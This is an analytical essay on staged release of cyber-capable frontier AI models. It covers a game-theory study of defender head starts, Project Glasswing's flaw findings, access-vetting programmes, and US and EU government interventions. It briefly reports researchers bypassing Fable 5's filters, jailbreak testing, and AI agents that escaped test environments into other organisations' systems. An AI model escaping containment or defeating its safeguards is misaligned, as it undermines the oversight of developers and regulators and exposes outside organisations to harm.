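In the main result, which covers two flaws, the best window for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Attack frequency falls from 0.34 with a public release to 0.27, and defender welfare rises by 3.48 units. Landolt and colleagues subtract 0.05 units for each round of delay, or 1.2 units in total, so the gain outweighs the delay. A much longer wait would add little, because the gain would be only about 3.75 units even if the attacker never caught up.

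They also tried giving each new model to both sides at once, using five models from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. The frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender ended up hardly better off. In this game, defenders gain from being ahead of attackers but gain almost nothing from better models that everyone has.

But the probabilities behind these numbers are a language model's estimates. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and estimate from benchmark results how often each step would succeed. To allow for error, they reran the game with values drawn from the spread of the panel's answers, and early access for defenders came out best in 80% to 95% of the runs. These reruns account only for disagreement among five versions of one model, which could all be wrong in the same direction.

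The 168 days depend on the delay cost, for which there is no public data either. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of costs and chose one at which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. With one flaw, the best window at that cost is 12 rounds. Some head start was better than immediate release at every cost they tried, so the case for having a window is stronger than the case for any particular length. They present the result as a strategy, not a precise duration, which seems right.

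The game also has at most three flaws, while real maintainers may face hundreds. It is limited to three because the number of situations to compute grows exponentially with the number of flaws.

The most important assumption is that attackers are certain to have only the older model until the window closes. Nobody in the game steals the new model or poses as a defender to get it, and no rival developer releases an equally good one. The whole benefit comes from defenders having a better model than attackers, so a single attacker inside the trusted group could remove much of that benefit.

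### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave its Mythos Preview model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic had concluded that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that the safeguards for a public release weren't ready yet. It offered up to $100 million of free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

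By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

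In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. It chose organisations that maintain code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water and healthcare companies, which were mostly missing from the first. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

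### How long the window lasted

Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, 63 days after Glasswing launched. Some partners had started several weeks before the launch, and the 150 members who joined later had a week before the public release.

Sixty-three days is nine rounds of Landolt and colleagues' game. At their rates, an attacker with Opus 4.6 would have about a 48% chance of finding a given flaw and writing an exploit for it within nine rounds, compared with about 77% for an attacker with Mythos Preview. A 63-day head start would help defenders, but attackers with the older model would still often beat them to a flaw.

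Fable 5 didn't quite end the defenders' head start, however. An attacker who can't get past its filters gets answers from the older Opus 4.8 and so remains a step behind, much as in the game. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the filters across many kinds of request, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. From 6 October, 26 weeks after the launch, vetted security workers beyond Glasswing could apply for Mythos-class models with fewer restrictions, but the general public still couldn't.

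So there are at least two windows to measure, one of nine weeks for the model's general abilities and one of more than half a year for its hacking abilities. A developer that can separate these abilities can give defenders a head start without making programmers and novelists wait. The game doesn't include this option, but Landolt and colleagues list safeguards among the additions they would like to make.

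The separation depends on the filters, which Anthropic judged itself. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from regarding no existing safeguards as sufficient to releasing a public version. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop the robust safeguards it would need for general access, and on 9 June it announced that its safeguards were robust enough. The last test results may have arrived that week, but Anthropic hadn't published a standard beforehand that would let anyone else check its judgment.

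### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Early access helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. The best public evidence comes from open-source software, where Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects. By 22 May, the model had flagged 6,202 possible flaws that it rated high or critical. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

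Anthropic offered three explanations for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic's count probably missed some patches. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, were also already overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

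The later figures make it possible to check these explanations. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its reports. The dashboard's totals aren't comparable with the 75 out of 530 because they include flaws of every severity found by any of Anthropic's models. But Coopersmith (2026) recorded the totals for 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, so they can be compared with the totals for November.

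| Flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of flaws without a patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. The 90-day explanation still applies to flaws reported after early August, which probably make up a large share of the total. But it no longer applies to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, because their 90 days had ended by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those early reports, more than 60% of them would have had no known patch.

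Unannounced fixes and reports that maintainers rejected must account for some of the remainder. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, and some of those may be false alarms. Overload is still the best-supported explanation. Outside reviewers are short of time too, and by November had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws the models had found. The dashboard counts a patch once a maintainer releases it, even if few people have installed it.

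Defenders did much better where the organisation that found a flaw also owned the code. Mozilla could fix its 271 flaws without waiting for anyone. Anthropic's business customers used a scanning tool with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code. This supports choosing partners that can repair what they find. It also slightly weakens the case for early access, because the customers patched these flaws with a model that attackers could use too.

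The game partly accounts for this problem. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates one at a time, the rates for writing and testing patches had the largest effect on how the defender fared. Their rates for a single patch aren't obviously too optimistic, since writing and testing one takes almost six weeks on average in the game, compared with the two weeks that Anthropic reports for a serious flaw. But the game doesn't include a queue of flaws waiting to be patched. A maintainer who needs two weeks for each flaw and receives 40 reports has more than a year of work, no matter how good the model that found them is.

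### Whether anyone can check the numbers

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, criticized the May update in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He welcomed the discovery of so many flaws but found it strange that almost none had been patched, and he thought something about the data was "fishy". His main complaint was that Anthropic refused to release details and expected people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

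Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of an unpatched flaw, because publishing them would show attackers where to look. But outsiders still can't confirm the totals, so this doesn't answer Schneier. The figure of more than 10,000 flaws at partner organisations is the hardest to check, since it comes from companies examining their own private code.

As a partial remedy, Anthropic publishes a ledger with a cryptographic hash for each finding, a string of characters computed from the finding's details that reveals nothing about them. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company hasn't altered them. Until then, the hash doesn't show whether the flaw is real or serious.

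By the time Glasswing was almost five months old, the ledger had enough entries for an outside check. Garrity (2026) reviewed it in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity also questioned what share of the findings were real, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones.

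That last doubt seems the weakest. A real finding can still be withdrawn, for instance because someone else reported it first, and the outside firms' figure had risen to 94.2% by November, although Anthropic engaged those firms. The gap in severity is more damaging because Anthropic's headline figures rely on the model's own severity ratings, though its May update did estimate that checking would reduce the 6,202 to nearly 3,900. So the flaws are mostly real and there are many of them, but the number of dangerous ones is well below Anthropic's headline figure.

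### Who counts as a defender

A developer that wants to favour defenders needs a way to identify them. Anthropic began Glasswing with a small group, considering how much damage an attack on each organisation would do. OpenAI began with individuals. Its Trusted Access for Cyber, introduced in February 2026, let them pass an automated identity check and get fewer refusals on security work. In April, OpenAI added higher tiers, the top one with access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to be more permissive. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much smaller group. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software* reported that by May the programme had thousands of individuals and hundreds of organisations, including Cisco and Goldman Sachs.

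The difference in size reflects a trade-off, because adding members puts more defenders to work but also gives attackers more chances to get in. Suppose, for illustration, that each trusted organisation has an independent 1% chance of letting an attacker use the model, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee. The chance of at least one breach is about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. With thousands, a breach is close to certain. A large programme therefore has to rely on monitoring as well as on choosing its members carefully. A breach still differs from a public release, because the developer can watch the account and close it. In its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI concedes that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

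OpenAI decides case by case who gets access. *Trusted Access for Cyber*, its help page from June, lists the factors it considers, which are the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risk, the intended use, and how far the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Members may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and a commercial contract doesn't guarantee access to the most permissive model. In August, OpenAI moved to two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for more closely supervised work such as penetration testing, in which a hired team breaks into a client's systems to find weak points.

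A security researcher whom the software rejects in error loses the head start, and the refusal can be hard to contest. In a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one user quoted a reply from the company's support staff saying that they could neither override nor explain a failed identity check, and that the process allowed no retries or appeals. This is one complaint, and OpenAI may have changed the process since.

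Anthropic now publishes more detailed requirements. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), rebuilt in October, has three tiers, and existing Glasswing members move into the highest.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | What they have to show | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | Identity, a description of the work, basic account security | Two days |
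| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | An established testing team or recognised credentials, background checks, tighter security | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids and flight software | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, and a need that the tier below can't meet | None |

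A penetration-testing firm can qualify for the middle tier with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs at least a year in business, two certified testers, public information about its services, and proof of recent work. An independent researcher can't get beyond the first tier, however skilled. This is probably a result of having to check thousands of applications quickly, since confirming a registry entry takes minutes and assessing a person's ability and intentions takes much longer. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government.

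Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees policy violations. Under both programmes, members have to explain themselves to the developer, and neither company describes an outside body that a rejected applicant could turn to.

Both developers also help defenders without adding them to the trusted group. Most hospitals and water companies have no team that could run such a model, and each new account is another that an attacker could steal. *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes OpenAI's partner programme, in which 16 approved firms, including IBM, KPMG and Cloudflare, use the models on their clients' systems. The clients receive the findings but don't get access to the model. Some or all of the safeguards, such as logging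 and human oversight, depend on the engagement.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is greatest when users can steer the model directly. Someone who can only press a button and receive a suggested patch can't ask for an exploit instead. A list of flaws is still useful to a thief, which is why Anthropic's own scanning tool is meant for code that the customer owns. But offering the model through such restricted tools lets a developer give thousands of organisations the benefits of early access while keeping the number of people who can prompt the model small.

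Early access does less for the volunteer maintainers who have a backlog of reports. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that patch open-source software or automate the work, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for those who protect essential services. Credits pay for more use of a model, which can draft patches, but someone who knows the project still has to decide whether to accept them. Maintainers told Anthropic they were short of time for that work.

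## The view that an outside body should hold the gate

Whether a developer gates a release on its own evidence or gives defenders a head start, it makes the final decision itself, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did with Fable 5. Supporters of an outside gate argue that a company that profits from a release shouldn't judge the evidence for it, just as drug makers don't approve their own drugs. Their objection doesn't depend on showing that either company judged badly.

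The problem would remain even if developers were honest, because most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Suppose launching a model is worth $2 billion, all of which goes to its developer, and carries a 1% chance of an attack that does $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, more than the launch is worth. But a developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion. It could accept the 1% estimate, calculate correctly and still decide to launch. An outside body could count the whole $5 billion. It could also apply the same rule to every developer, so that a cautious company wouldn't lose customers to a careless one.

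But officials have their own incentives. People will blame a regulator for approving a model that does harm, but few will notice the useful models it held up. Moving the decision to a regulator may therefore replace a bias towards release with a bias towards delay. The result depends largely on the standard the regulator has to apply and on whether anyone can contest its decisions.

### A release gate run by a regulator

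Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a system that begins before training and ends with a gate of this kind. A developer planning a training run of more than 10^26 calculations would notify the government and, in time, might have to submit a safety case. The developer would also have to protect the model's weights from theft. Auditors would check usage reports from the largest data centres for signs of an undeclared run.

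Independent testers, such as government AI safety institutes, would examine the model during and after training, perhaps with access to its weights. A regulator would then decide whether to authorise its release. The developer would carry the burden of proof, since the tests would have to show that the model and its safeguards together were acceptably safe. If they didn't, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training on different data, so the developer would know what to fix.

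Belfield suggests that governments could enforce all this by denying uncooperative companies the large numbers of advanced chips needed to train frontier models. That would hurt more than most fines, because a company without the chips couldn't train its next model.

The proposal leaves the content of the tests to the institutes and standards bodies. It has no figure for "acceptably safe", no deadline for the regulator and no procedure for appeals. The United States began vetting models in 2026 without settling those matters either.

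### The executive order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a threshold for classifying a model as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects government networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

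Those 30 days come before the partner stage. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that public release usually follows that stage, so the public may wait much longer. If partners then had a model to themselves for 63 days, as long as the gap between the launches of Glasswing and Fable 5, the public would get it about three months after the government did.

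Developers take part voluntarily. The order cannot be read as creating a licensing or approval requirement, and it gives nobody a right that they could enforce in court. In principle, a developer that disliked the NSA's finding could release its model anyway.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Fable 5, which it had released to the public three days earlier, and Mythos 5. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreign members of its own staff in the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order. The letter also threatened "prompt criminal and civil"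 penalties, Reuters reported in the Miami Herald. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter gave no specific reason, so Anthropic had to guess in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, that the government had learned of a way around the model's filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later supplied the details. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

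Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and all eight models it tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, came to a similar view after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to the Associated Press (*OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, Los Angeles Times).

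Mayer Brown, another law firm, is more sympathetic to the government. Its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the government's fear that foreign military intelligence might get hold of the models, given their reported offensive abilities. This doesn't really contradict Stamos, because Mythos 5 without filters could be dangerous in the wrong hands even if Amazon's prompts unlocked nothing that other models couldn't do. But the case for suspending Fable 5 required both the danger and a bypass that exposed it, and nobody has published evidence of such a bypass.

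A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that government officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved its deployment. If that is right, Fable 5 passed an outside check, and the government reversed the result within three days.

The legal basis was new too. Commerce relied on a 2018 export law covering emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using those grounds against every foreign person. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, wasn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked the power to control it.

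Legion LegalTech, a startup that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* recounts that the company dropped the case once access returned. The lawsuit therefore never settled whether the department had exceeded its authority.

The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", citing "significant progress" on the risks in a letter that Fortune (2026) quotes. He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he did this after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks.

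Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. The company reported that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The testers may have formed that opinion only after the order, but it is still odd, because the suspension was based on the old safeguards being weak.

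Anthropic acknowledged that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The standard would score a bypass on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first criterion. A published standard would have let outsiders argue about the order in June, but the companies under review are writing this one.

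### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. In OpenAI's tests, the strongest version, Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't build a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI placed it below its Critical threshold. OpenAI still began the release with a few trusted partners because the government asked it to, and told the government who they were, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The Associated Press put the number of approved customers at roughly 20, and OpenAI didn't name them publicly.

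OpenAI objected in the same announcement to such a process becoming "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including developers, foreign partners and cyber defenders. The point about defenders is serious, because the main argument for a restricted preview is that it helps them, and 20 customers is a tenth of the number of organisations in Project Glasswing. OpenAI said it had agreed because this looked like the surest way to a wide release within weeks.

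That turned out to be right. CAISI ran further tests, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and the public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, after 13 days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" because companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases.

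The official had a point legally, because no statute obliged OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had just watched the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's product in an afternoon. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in the June order (S&P Global, 2026). A process backed by that threat is barely voluntary. And if officials don't formally grant permission, they don't have to give reasons for withholding it.

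### Britain's institute and the confidential framework

In September the dispute turned to which government should test models first. Britain's AI Security Institute had routinely tested leading models before release, by agreement with developers. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until US agencies had tested them. An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and described this as its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

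The institute had kept some of its access. It had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic didn't give it Mythos 5.1, saying that only a set of US organisations could use that model. The order of testing matters because developers don't wait long. If the US takes its full 30 days, Britain's testers may have only a few days with the model before launch, or none.

By then the administration had written the framework the June order called for, but had kept it confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish it. The 28 organisations that signed ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but wanted to see the standards and procedures. Small developers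 can't prepare for a test they know about only from the news, and the organisations warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promised four layers of control. Internal controls monitor the models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

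Under the Accord, an outside auditor assesses a company's controls, but nothing in the four layers requires the auditor's consent before a model is released. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord neither sets up a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single way of testing. Trump called the Accord morally binding and wanted companies to police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts this with June, when he had ordered a regime for government scrutiny before release.

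The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies have to settle the minimum standards.

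### Criteria, decisions and appeals

| Measure | Published criterion | Who decides | Route of appeal | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | None, because the threshold is classified | NSA director, after consulting other officials | None, but developers may decline to take part | No end date |
| Export-control order, 12 June | None | Commerce Department | Licence application or lawsuit | Partly on 26 June, fully on 30 June |
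| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | None | OpenAI, at the government's request | None | 9 July |
| US tests before British ones, September | None | National Cyber Director's office asks, developers choose | None | For each model, once US agencies have tested it |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Four layers of control, with no pass mark | Each company | None | Deadlines of 31 December and 31 January |

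Anthropic had written on 12 June that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair and clear legal process grounded in technical facts. None of the five measures fits that description. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter dated 18 June, raised concerns about the wider consequences of using export law in this way. At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies.

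Speed counts in favour of the order of 12 June. When Commerce heard about the bypass, Fable 5 was already public, the framework under the June order didn't exist yet, and the order itself ruled out licensing. Anyone who learned the technique could have used it that evening. Commerce could act at once because its letters to individual companies, unlike export licences, don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler told the committee that no review by other agencies was required. It's hard to name another American body that could have stopped the model the same day, though Kessler didn't claim that nobody else could have stepped in. If Amazon's researchers had found a universal jailbreak, keeping the model offline for 18 days would have been easily justified.

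The need for speed can excuse the lack of a hearing before the letter, but it doesn't explain why the government still hadn't published the order or its reasons, as a legal analysis in Just Security observed. A law could allow an emergency suspension that lapses after, say, ten days unless the agency publishes its grounds and hears the company. Under such a law, the department could have acted just as fast on 12 June, but it would have had to explain publicly why a bypass that added so little justified taking the model away from everyone.

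### The capacity of the testing centre

A regulator that can't produce its own evidence relies on the developer's. The US testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Anthropic offered Glasswing's partners free use worth up to ten times the US centre's annual budget.

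The centre, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has also had unstable leadership. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the parent institute has doubled as acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

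Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but outsiders would struggle to notice any softening without published reports.

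The workload has also grown. In 2024 Belfield expected only a few companies to carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on the same day, 22 September 2026. Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra had all come out since June. Some of these models may share a training run, but a release gate has to review each model and its safeguards.

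Agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, take more effort to test. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate them, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is correct can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way, so somebody has to examine every step.

Developers are offering to fill the gap. Anthropic has promised to give the government a large amount of computing power, help with designing evaluations, and staff to work alongside government testers. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Government money would leave the centre more independent than borrowed staff and computers would. A tester that relies on a developer's computers and engineers can still find problems, but it depends on the company's goodwill for the next test.

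### The European Union's powers

The European Union has something closer to the legal process that Anthropic asked for. Its AI Act sets out publicly what developers of general-purpose models must do, and requires those whose models pose systemic risk to assess and reduce it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as TNW reported that month. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. In June, an American developer had no published duty to check its conduct against and could only negotiate, apply for a licence or sue.

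But developers don't need the Commission's approval before they launch a general-purpose model in Europe. The Commission can investigate and restrict a model already on the market, so its power is more like a product recall than Belfield's release gate. The Act gives developers a reason to prepare their evidence early, but they still decide whether to release.

How far the Act applies before a model's release is in dispute. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, and TNW noted that some lawyers think the research exemption places such tests outside the Act. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but a company can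 argue that it never meant the test to leave the laboratory. If that argument succeeds, the Commission will have to wait until a model is on the market before it can act, even when the harm comes from testing it.

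## The view that systems should be released widely and early

Supporters of wide and early release object to making most people wait, whether developers, vetted defenders or regulators use the pre-release window. Some think that only ordinary use reveals what is wrong with a system. Others think it is unfair to give a powerful tool to a few organisations first. Still others want people to have their own copies, which nobody can take away. A person can hold one of these positions without the others. OpenAI argues for learning from use but keeps the weights of its best models to itself. Schneier objects to Anthropic choosing who gets defended first but doesn't ask it to give everyone the model.

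### Learning from use

OpenAI releases a system, watches how people use it, and uses what it learns to make the next one safer, an approach it calls iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last, so experience with the current one is the best preparation for the next. If a single system were instead going to leap from toy problems to transforming the world, developers could only rehearse by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous.

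GPT-3 is a good example of what a developer can learn this way. OpenAI had worried most about disinformation. Earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on people writing long pieces, so it limited how much text the model could produce at once. A pilot study then found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the bigger danger. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI also caught hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse the model, some for purposes it hadn't expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products.

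Supporters also argue that gradual release gives the rest of society time to adjust. For example, a school can change its essay assignments when chatbots can write passable essays, before later models can write excellent ones. OpenAI wrote in its April 2026 principles that society has to contend with "each successive level of AI capability" (quoted in Euronews, 2026).

This is also a form of staged release, but each stage is a new generation of models, which everyone gets at the same time. OpenAI followed a similar principle with GPT-2 in 2019, although the stages were four sizes of a single generation. Nolan reports that Brundage, the company's former policy lead, considered that release fully consistent with iterative deployment because OpenAI had put the model out in increments and shared lessons at each step.

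Staging by user group limits how many people a failure can reach, while staging by generation limits how far a new model can go beyond what people have already learned to handle. Staging by generation works only if the steps between releases are small, and withholding models can make them larger. If a developer keeps two generations in-house and releases the third, the public has to adapt to three generations of change at once.

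Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. He wasn't convinced that the changes between OpenAI's systems would be that small. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers, objected that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before the developer has dealt with them.

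OpenAI's record is better evidence for learning from use than for early public release. GPT-3 began as a private beta, and OpenAI ended the waiting list only after it was more confident that it could detect misuse. With the long-task model of July 2026, employees found failures that tests had missed, and OpenAI turned those failures into new tests before it restored limited access. Employees can find much of what a model does wrong, but their use is much less likely to show how outsiders will use it. For example, OpenAI's employees were unlikely to use GPT-3 to sell fake cures.

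### Who gets left out

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) presents the future as a choice between a few companies holding power and many people sharing it. OpenAI is one of those few companies and sells access to its models, so the most useful statements of this objection to staged release come from people outside the groups selected for early access.

In April, Schneier (2026) objected in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge. What Comes Next May Push Us Beyond* that a private company was deciding which parts of the world's critical infrastructure to defend first. If Anthropic overlooked the software in a hospital or power grid, the people harmed as a result would have had no say in that decision.

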